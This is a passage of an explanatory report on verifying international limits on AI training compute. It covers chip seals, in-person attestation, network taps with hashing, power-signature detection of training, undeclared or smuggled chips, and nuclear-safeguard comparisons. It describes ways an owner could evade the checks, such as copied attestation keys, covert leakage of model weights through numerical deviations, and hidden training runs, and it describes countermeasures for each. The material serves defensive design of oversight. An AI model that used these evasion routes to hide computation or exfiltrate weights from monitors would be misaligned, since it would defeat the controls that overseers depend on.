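Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction the attribution problem. It gives cheaters an excuse, and it could also lead a verifier to treat every bug as a deliberate violation, which would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

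As a remedy, he proposes that the parties test the system before it goes into service to learn what its typical false alarms look like and where they come from. They would also agree on a sequence of increasingly intrusive disclosures that always ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice. He does not specify the sequence and asks readers for suggestions, including lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

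Probably no procedure could guarantee such an ending, because a stray bit flip may leave no trace to investigate, and an owner can lose a failed part or record over a video. A more realistic aim is to limit how often an owner can use the excuse. Over ten visits with 296 checks each, an honest owner with a 1% false-alarm rate would have about 30 alarms, while an owner with 125 altered servers would have about 59. If the agreed limit were 46, the honest owner would hardly ever exceed it, but the cheater would exceed it about 95% of the time, even if it could plausibly explain every alarm.

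This takes five years at two visits a year, unless inspectors can pool results from several of the owner's sites. It also misses small violations, since ten altered servers would add only two or three alarms over that period. It assumes that innocent failures are unrelated, but a bad batch of seals could put an honest owner over the limit in one summer. The verifier could guard against that by keeping seals from every batch in its own data centers. If those failed just as often, the batch would be the cause.

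### Trials before the first inspection

Both sides would have to accept in advance how often the check misses tampering and how often it fails a server that no one has tampered with. Trials can establish the second rate, the false-alarm rate, fairly well. If 299 untampered servers all pass, both sides can be 95% confident that it is below 1%. In these trials, the seals would have to stay in place as long as they would in service, in a working data center with its heat, vibration and repairs, because some faults appear only with age.

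The same trial could include servers altered without the inspectors' knowledge. If a team tampered with 29 servers and the inspectors identified every one, the parties could be 95% confident that the check detects at least 90% of tampering of that kind. The result would be much weaker evidence about methods the team had not tried. A state that had found a better method would have a strong reason to keep it out of the trial, so the verifier should hire its own attackers and plan its samples around a lower detection rate than the one measured against them.

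The owner would also gain from a high agreed false-alarm rate, because more real violations could then pass as innocent failures. If it ran the trial alone, it could handle the seals carelessly and report that 5% fail. Joint trials in both countries' data centers would make this harder, particularly if each country knew the other would get the same allowance. The parties would also need to revise the rates as seals improve, and a body like the Bilateral Consultative Commission could do that without renegotiating the treaty.

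## Which weaknesses of attestation seals and inspections can repair

Seals and inspectors help a great deal when the owner has to open, move or replace hardware to make an attestation report false. But an owner can also cheat without touching the declared hardware, for example by running forbidden work on a sealed server or by buying chips that inspectors never hear about. In those cases the verifier needs other evidence.

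### Tying a key to a machine

A correct attestation report shows that some device holds a particular chip's key, but not which device. An inspector can find out by challenging the chip while standing next to it. The following procedure starts with the attestation done on the spot during a first visit and adds a memory test that Cankaya describes.

1. The inspector chooses a server, checks its seal, opens it and reads the identifiers on its eight chips.
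2. The owner unplugs the network cables and covers the server with radio shielding. The inspector connects a portable device.
3. The device sends each chip a different nonce at the same moment, and the chips sign their reports.
4. The device fills all the server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the replies.
5. The inspector records the keys, identifiers, rack position and seal number in a single entry and puts on a new seal before leaving the server.

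The memory test guards against a small hidden device that holds eight copied keys and answers in place of the real chips. Such a device could sign the reports but could not store as much data as eight H100s. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes. He knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from the next's, so the test requires disconnecting the cables between servers.

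Once the server is sealed, the verifier can challenge the same keys from abroad. If the seal is still intact at the next visit, nobody has opened the server to take out a chip or its key. Each chip has its own key, so an owner would have to open at least 125 servers to forge reports for 1,000 sealed chips. In the cluster of 12,500 servers considered earlier, inspectors who checked about 300 at random would probably find at least one that had been opened.

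Seals and inspections still leave two gaps. A firmware flaw might let the owner read a key without breaking a seal. The owner might also have copied the key before the first inspection. The genuine chip would then pass an in-person test, and after the inspectors left, it could do forbidden work while another device signed its reports. New attestation keys would not solve this on an H100, because the chip derives them from the secret in its fuses, and anyone who had copied that secret could calculate them too.

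Custody from the factory onwards would prevent early copying of a chip's key, but it can't protect chips that owners already have. Tee and Happel's method of fingerprinting a working GPU might expose a copied key, although only small tests support it so far. For older chips, the verifier would do better to rely on evidence from outside the chip.

### Altered and relocated chips

A seal on the lid shows that someone has opened a server, and the camera recordings and repair log help explain why. But an owner could carry the whole server to another building without disturbing the lid. Inspectors could detect this with a second seal between the server and its rack, and with cameras covering the exits. Remote timing is far too coarse to detect a move between buildings.

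Months could pass between a break-in and the next visit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that protected chips should frequently send a signal that they are intact, and that someone should investigate any chip that misses one. This would shorten the delay to minutes or hours. But a cluster of 100,000 chips might have about 25 ordinary failures a day, and the owner would have to account for each one. An owner who wanted to tamper with a few chips could report them as ordinary failures, so the inspectors would need to examine some of the failed chips.

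Seals and cameras also cannot reveal changes the owner made before they were installed, so inspectors have to look for those changes by examining random samples in a laboratory.

### Work that no report covers

Suppose an owner restarts a genuine, sealed chip overnight with its confidential mode off, trains a forbidden model and restores the approved settings by morning. The seal and the camera recordings would show nothing unusual. To detect this, the verifier needs a continuous record from outside the chip. Cankaya would use network taps to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, then check random samples.

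1. A tap hashes each batch of data that crosses the boundary, whether it is a customer's question, a model's answer or a file.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier by optical fibre. On the way, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and chooses when to send it on. The verifier's tap therefore cannot hide a message in the light or its timing.
3. Splitters give both sides copies. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else, and the tap checks that the prover has passed them on unchanged.
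4. The prover stores the data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover has to deliver the matching data to a guarded room inside its own data center. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the check.
6. Three small clusters in the room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the job and judge whether the rules allowed it. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

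A verifier that checks a large AI job by repeating it needs powerful chips, and it may have none that it trusts. Cankaya proposes using untrusted chips without telling them the result the prover claimed. A simple machine that the verifier trusts gives the AI chip the inputs, waits for its result and compares that with the claimed one. A dishonest chip that doesn't know the claimed result can pass only by doing the calculation.

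Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded room. They let a prover show mathematically that it ran a job as claimed, without revealing the model or the data. The proofs are slow to generate, and proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took a GPU 803 seconds. But Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 random requests to such a model each day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules.

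Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would apply the tapping method to all the lines out of a data center. An owner could smuggle out information in packet fields that the sender can fill with arbitrary numbers, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message.

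In a worst case, the prover would have to store the output of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, with each token sent in a 200-byte wrapper. That is 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at less than 1% of the cost of the data center, and compression would reduce the storage cost.

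Such a tap makes it hard to take the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not directly reveal the work. The largest remaining leak is in the model's ordinary answers. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently between runs, so anyone repeating a job has to tolerate small deviations, in which an owner can hide information. At a tenth of a bit per token, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is 8,000 times the limit of 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example for radio and other hidden signals.

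Repeating the computation exactly would close this leak. This requires the prover to log details such as how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that produces identical results, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Training is harder to monitor than answering requests because the chips in a training run exchange far more data with one another than they send outside. The verifier therefore has to put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it, and Cankaya lists whether such internal taps are practical as an open question. He also proposes comparing the work the prover has declared with the work its chips could have done in the same time. If the declared jobs accounted for 95% of the capacity of 100,000 chips, hidden work could have occupied the equivalent of at most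 5,000 chips.

A tap is useless if the owner can run another cable around it, so inspectors have to trace the cables. Seals on the connectors would support this by showing whether anyone had moved the cables.

### Chips that the owner never declared

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would detect forbidden work on declared chips 99% of the time but find a hidden data center only 40% of the time. The cheater will build the hidden data center, so the chance of detection is 40%, and better seals on the declared chips will not raise it.

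Finding hidden chips starts with counting. If monitors know how many chips left the factory and inspectors know how many they have sealed, the difference is the number of chips missing. Seals and cameras at declared sites help keep that number from growing. To find the missing chips, the verifier has to search, using satellite images, records from companies that sell power and cooling equipment, and tips from staff or intelligence agencies. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

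Hiding a data center well can also mean telling more people about it. For example, Baker and colleagues note that a state that built one underwater to hide it from satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how. Developing large AI models has also taken many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the staff who built and maintained the data centers. The numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

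Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to look for small groups of chips as well as large ones.

The table sets the practices against the four failures.

| Practice | Stolen or copied key | Altered or moved chip | Work that no report covers | Undeclared chips |
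|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Make extraction after sealing riskier | Show that someone opened a server | Protect taps and connectors | No help |
| Cameras and repair logs | Show who had access | Show removals and exchanges | No help | Show declared chips leaving |
| Challenge in person | Shows whether the key is in the server, but not whether a copy exists | Ties the key to a rack position | Covers only the moment of the visit | No help |
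| Custody from the factory | Prevents copying before sealing | Shows exchanges in transit | No help | Shows how many chips are missing |
| Network taps and repeated jobs | Give evidence that does not depend on the key | Little help | Main remedy | No help |
| Electricity readings | No help | Little help | Limit hidden work at declared sites | May reveal a large site |
| Staff reports, searches and intelligence | May expose those involved | May expose those involved | May expose those involved | Main remedy |
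| **What remains** | Keys copied early or through software | Tampering before the first visit or during repairs | Results hidden in ordinary traffic | Small, scattered sites and chips sold before any registry |

### When layers multiply

If two independent checks each miss a violation 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. A third independent check with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.8%. This is why it is attractive to combine seals, cameras, taps and attestation, none of which is reliable enough alone.

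The gain shrinks quickly if the checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose that with probability *c* a common cause, such as a bribed guard, defeats all the checks at once, and that otherwise each misses the violation independently with probability *q*. Two checks then both miss it with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*².

If *c* is 10% and each check still misses 20% of violations overall, *q* is about 11%, and both checks miss about 11% of violations instead of 4%. A third check reduces this only to about 10%. If the common cause accounts for every miss, a second check leaves the figure at 20%.

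Common causes of failure are easy to overlook. One company might supply both the cameras and the seal readers, or the same insider might edit the repair log and choose which recordings to keep. A cheater will look for such overlaps, so past accidental malfunctions may make the checks seem more independent than they are. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. Two independent checks that each fail 1% of sound servers will together flag almost 2%.

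Multiplication also applies only to checks on the same kind of violation. Three excellent checks on declared servers do not make up for a poor search for hidden ones, because an owner who hides servers needs to evade only the search.

### The cryptography that several layers share

In a joint statement in early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that each company had discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, not faults in one company's product. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

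Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in attestation reports. If they do, a forger might be able to calculate a valid signature without touching the chip. The reports could then be false even if every seal in the data center were intact. Electronic seals and network taps that sign their messages by the same method would have the same weakness. Passive seals, cameras and server counts would be unaffected.

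Hashes are probably safe, because one of the post-quantum standards is built from ordinary hash functions and the statement says those standards are unaffected. This favors network taps, since Cankaya and colleagues rely mainly on hashes and optical splitters. The flexHEG design depends more on signatures, for example to approve changes to its rules. Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures for this purpose in April 2025.

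A firmware update might let a chip already in use create a post-quantum key, but the chip would normally sign the new key with the old one. Inspectors could avoid relying on the old key by recording the new one in person, as they would on a first visit. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Visiting 10 million chips would take longer, about three years with the number of inspectors estimated earlier.

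### Three proposals for combining the pieces

Researchers disagree about which part of the system to rely on most. Petrie and Aarne want to improve the chips and enclose them, Baker and colleagues want several separate layers, and Cankaya wants to avoid any chip that both sides would have to trust.

| | Improve and seal the chips | Build six layers | Trust no shared chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Petrie and Aarne | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya; Cankaya and colleagues |
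| Requirements | An enclosure and a rule-checking processor for the chips; help from chip makers or data center operators; random inspections | Chip security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence | Taps on every outside line, a guarded room with three clusters, exact repetition of jobs and constant monitoring of the building |
| Cost | $10 million to $100 million to develop; ideally no more than 1–2% added to the cost of a data center | No overall estimate; possibly one tap or sensor per chip, which means millions of devices | Below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
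| Readiness | One to three years for an added enclosure; 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in hardware to take over | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence soon; the technical layers need much more research | Meant to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has built the gateway |

The flexHEG approach gives the closest view of what a chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card beside each chip with one that contains the rule-checking processor, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. An outside company could make the card without redesigning the chip. The processor could also enforce an agreement by preventing the chip from running unless it regularly received a licence. The other two proposals rely mainly on detecting violations, although Baker and colleagues discuss chips that block forbidden work.

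The most serious objection is that so much depends on one enclosure. Someone who gets through it can reach the chip, the processor and the signing key together, so these are not independent layers of protection. Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure needs only to stop an owner from altering many chips unnoticed. That seems a fair standard for a covert adversary, but no published trial shows that any enclosure meets it. Built-in hardware would also come late. If a chip maker started work in January 2027, the new chips would not displace the old ones from leading AI development until between 2030 and 2034.

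Baker and colleagues argue that any one of their six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers also protect one another. For example, an owner who wanted to slip an altered design into a chip factory would need accomplices there. A specialist they interviewed said many employees would by default know about such a change, and any of them could report it.

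Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which I think is too generous. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on somebody revealing the secret, and the paper acknowledges that a state could limit a violation to a small, closely watched team. That would weaken all three layers. The technical layers overlap too, since taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data. Six layers may therefore give only as much protection as three or four independent ones.

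Cankaya's system could use existing AI chips, and each side would have to trust only its own computers and some simple optical parts. Harack and colleagues describe a similar combination of special-purpose devices in data centers and a separate facility that both sides have verified.

Cankaya's proposal depends on the security of the building as much as flexHEG depends on the security of its enclosure. If the owner can install a hidden transmitter or an unrecorded cable, the taps will miss the violation even though they hash everything correctly. The guarded room poses the opposite danger, because the verifier's own machines would be working there on the prover's models and customer data. Cankaya says that a leak of only a few bits could matter. He thinks extreme precautions are practical because the room might hold only three racks. He has not yet settled how to power the machines, install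 them securely or feed data into them.

The three proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they would be ready at different times. States could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews almost at once, add taps to existing clusters if a prototype survives serious attacks, and require better enclosures on later generations of chips. Passive seals would be worth using throughout, because they cost little and do not depend on the same cryptography as the chips. But I agree with Cankaya that a seal should not be the only safeguard against false reports by a capable state.

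Undeclared chips would remain the hardest problem under all three. Baker and colleagues include searches, custody checks and intelligence in their plan, while Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden data centers from their scope. A flexHEG enclosure can restrict a hidden chip only if it was installed before the chip disappeared.

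## Where AI chips differ from fissile material

The practices described so far come mostly from the control of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. AI chips resemble it in some useful ways. Inspectors can count and seal both, and both are so hard to make that few states could produce them in secret. Chip production is the more concentrated of the two. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, while many countries mine uranium.

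This concentration may not last. Huawei has built a data center in Inner Mongolia that uses its own Ascend chips, but the site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to *Our latest work* by the research organisation Epoch AI.

### Baker's comparison with arms control

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether an AI treaty would be harder to verify than the nuclear agreements that states have managed to verify. Baker, who was later the first author of the RAND paper on six layers of verification, reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests.

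In each group, the strongest system that states put into practice has had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. Other states discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after defeating it in the Gulf War. They then agreed on the additional protocol, which lets the IAEA look for undeclared sites.

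Baker concluded that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training to a level that arms control has managed, if they made two preparations:

1. They would develop ways to check AI hardware that protect secrets, are secure and have an acceptable price.
2. They would set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that let them close the gaps quickly once governments wanted to.

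The second preparation follows nuclear practice. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

Baker also roughly estimated that inspections of AI chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or, at worst, less than ten times as much. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centers. The inspectorate sketched earlier, with three and a half times the IAEA's field days, falls within Baker's range.

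Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system worked despite one at least as great, but an AI treaty would face all the difficulties at once. Most of the unsolved problem also lies in the first preparation, since nobody has yet shown that a chip can report accurately while a hostile state owns it. Baker acknowledges that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed, so the nuclear record doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught it.

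### No radiation to detect

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, so an inspector with a detector can tell a full container from a dummy. Enrichment plants also release tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip used for a year to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used for a year to answer customers' questions.

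However, chips draw power while they work. During training, they repeat the same cycle of calculation and data exchange many thousands of times, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this pattern and caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, but it required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. An owner who used it would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time, and either would give inspectors a better chance of noticing other evidence.

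The method requires a meter at the site, so it cannot find a data center that the verifier does not know about. One training cycle typically lasts seconds, so the hourly totals that owners might accept would not show the rhythm of these cycles. More frequent readings would again make owners fear that power data could expose their secrets.

Radiation has done little to reveal hidden nuclear sites. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, it had special powers after the war.

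On-site inspectors can learn less about past computing than about past uranium enrichment. Particles of enriched uranium can remain in a building after the owner has removed the enrichment machines. In an emptied data hall, inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes. These would suggest that chips had been there, but would not show what the chips had computed.

### Machines that have to keep running

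A cask of used nuclear fuel can stay sealed for years, whereas technicians have to keep opening AI servers for repairs. But chips are easier to account for than some nuclear material. Some plants process uranium or plutonium as liquids and powders, and inspectors there have to compare what goes in with what comes out. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Chips are separate, numbered objects, so a careful count has no such margin.

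The larger difference is that plutonium outside its declared place violates a treaty whatever the owner does with it, whereas the concern with AI chips is usually how the owner uses them. The same chips can run a model that answers medical questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Nuclear equipment can also be switched to a forbidden use. Baker notes that an operator can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapons material. But the IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes 3 to 12 months, while an owner can change the software on a chip in seconds.

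A treaty could avoid this problem by restricting possession instead. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many. The rule's simplicity may also help, since Lamberth and Scharre found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states have generally kept to complete bans in wartime better than to rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.

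But Lamberth and Scharre also compare AI to electricity, because it has countless civilian uses. A limit of 16 chips would bring many universities and ordinary companies under international monitoring. It would also be hard to enforce against anyone determined to evade it. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of these GPUs would reach the limit, and anyone can buy them in shops.

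### Models that leave the building

Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium leaves a store eight kilograms short, but copying a trained AI model leaves the original in place. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and the copy can fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Inspectors could not detect the copy by counting the chips that trained the model, and a state that had agreed to destroy a forbidden model could not prove that it had kept no copies.

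People can copy bomb designs too, and treaties control uranium and plutonium partly because a design is useless without them. A copied model is likewise useless without chips, and serving millions of users takes a great many. But a trained model is much closer to the finished product than a bomb design is. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the one-terabyte model. The draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would be enough to run a stolen copy, though only for a small number of users.

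The verifier has its best chance of catching a prohibited training run while it is under way, because the run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Once training is over, limits on data leaving the building matter more than any inventory of chips.

### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity allows for losses during processing. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way. The IAEA's glossary also gives a conversion time for each material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts:

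| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The detection time is the time available to notice a step towards a weapon before it is too late. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it should roughly match the conversion time. The conversion estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume the state has already built its secret workshops, tested its methods and made the bomb's other parts. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear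 activities.

A chip equivalent would be the number of chips that can complete a forbidden training run in a given time:

*N* = *C* / (*F* × *u* × *t*).

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *F* is the peak number a chip can do per second, *u* is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and I assume it achieves 40% of this.

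*C* is harder to choose. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a US export rule of January 2025 defined the frontier as 10²⁶ operations. CSIS places GPT-4 and similar models at about 10²⁵.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 90 days | H100s for a year |
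|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and similar models | 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Frontier in the US rule | 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 480,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

Given these figures, a treaty meant to prevent another Grok 4 might set the significant quantity at 160,000 H100s and the detection time at 90 days.

However, these two numbers depend on each other, unlike the nuclear ones. Doubling the number of chips cuts the time needed for the same training run roughly in half, whereas a state with twice as much plutonium can make two bombs but can't make the first one in half the time. A verifier would therefore have to limit the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they run, which comes to about 14.5 million chip-days for Grok 4.

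The detection time would therefore have to differ from site to site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all of it on one training run, which is unrealistic, it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in just over eight days. No schedule of visits is frequent enough to catch a run that short, so a verifier would need continuous records from such a fleet. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s would need about two and a half years to do the same amount of computing, leaving much more time to find it.

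Choosing *C* is also more arbitrary than choosing a weight of plutonium. Below a certain mass, plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Nobody has found a comparable threshold in AI, where slightly less computing usually produces a slightly worse model. Baker and colleagues decline to define large-scale computing by a precise number of chips because this could wrongly suggest that a particular quantity is known to be significant.

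### Why the number would age

The American export rule shows how quickly a limit on the number of chips can become outdated. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, the rule gave most countries a quota of roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which a country could double by making certain commitments to the US government. CSIS says the aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier of 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, 50,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if a country used them all for one run. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 35 times the quota. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) records that the rule is now defunct.

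Two opposing trends would make any such number out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A limit meant to keep a cheater from matching the best models could therefore rise from 160,000 H100s to 800,000 in a year. Longer training runs, which give a verifier more time, contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

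A computing limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates, in which the computing needed falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. It compares the models that used the least training computing to reach each level of ability, and it counts improvements made after the main training run.

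The next table shows how many H100s an owner would need to match Grok 4 in 90 days if each rate continued.

| Years later | 3 times less each year | 16 times less | 60 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 54,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 630 | 45 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 39 | 1 |

I doubt that the fastest rate could continue for three years, since a single chip would then match a giant cluster. But even the slowest rate would make a fixed limit of 160,000 chips useless within a year or two. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would last longer, about eight years at the slowest rate and just over three at the middle one. The treaty would also ban some AI research, presumably because the limit would otherwise weaken over time.

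Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to think that small hidden clusters would benefit less than these averages suggest. Much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help most in very large training runs, and much of the rest from better training data. A cheater could copy the data but could not get the benefits of scale without the chips.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. *Article V Chip Consolidation* notes that a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but that the search gets harder as the permitted number falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that small sites are hard to exempt from checks because their owners can combine them for a large run.

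The limit also has to exceed the verifier's measurement error. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. A significant quantity of 160,000 was therefore about 1% of the total, well below the 5% error assumed earlier for electricity readings.

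### Chips missing from the first inventory

A state's first declaration of its AI chips would probably be incomplete. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If all of them were as powerful as an H100, they would amount to nearly three of the significant quantities calculated above. But they are probably scattered among many owners, which would make them harder to find and combine.

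The estimate of chip smuggling is very uncertain. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Feldgoise compares the undetected schemes to the hidden part of an iceberg. The known schemes could be half of all smuggling or a tenth of it, and a verifier that subtracted declared chips from estimated production could not tell which.

Chips can be smuggled because they change hands so often. An American company designs a chip, a factory abroad makes it, and it may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British foreign policy institute Chatham House warns that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the means of controlling it.

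Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of methods for locating exported chips, including GPS and video inspections. Only physical inspections and timed replies to a remote challenge met their standards for accuracy, security, repeatability and verifiability. They simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. They would use inspections mainly to follow up on suspicious results. That seems right for export controls, where the seller has a list of the chips it exported. When a chip on the list does not reply, an inspector knows which chip to look for but does not know where it is.

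Under an arms agreement, owners would also have a reason to leave smuggled chips off the list. A Chinese company that declared them to American inspectors would be admitting a breach of American law. A treaty might therefore need an amnesty for chips that owners declared by a certain date, even though this would reward past smuggling.

Existing chips missing from a registry would matter less over time. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover about 62% of the world's capacity after one year, 85% after two and 94% after three. Old chips also wear out or become too inefficient to be worth running. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the same draft treaty, estimates that chips last only a few years and therefore proposes tighter control over the machines that make chips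 than over the chips themselves. By contrast, half of the plutonium isotope used in most bombs would remain after 24,000 years.

But better algorithms would offset some of this. Suppose nine-tenths of a hidden stock of chips had failed after four years, while the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year. The remaining tenth could then reach that ability about eight times as fast as the whole stock could have at the start. Models trained on those chips would be far behind the newest ones, but a treaty aimed at a particular dangerous ability would still need to account for the chips.

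### Private owners and the chemical-weapons model

Most AI chips belong to companies, and the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors would therefore also have to deal with many other firms that have their own trade secrets.

Nuclear companies also feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for safeguards. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report, which says that no leak of confidential safeguards information had been substantiated since 1970. But commercial secrecy can also prevent an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concern about proprietary information. That ban still has no inspectors,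 and the Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors exposed the programme.

Chemical weapons inspections may be a closer model for AI chips than nuclear inspections. The OPCW inspects private companies, and some of the chemicals they make have both civilian and military uses. Its 193 member states also accept challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice and, according to Wasil and colleagues, have no right to refuse them. An AI inspectorate would need similar rules for thousands of commercial sites.

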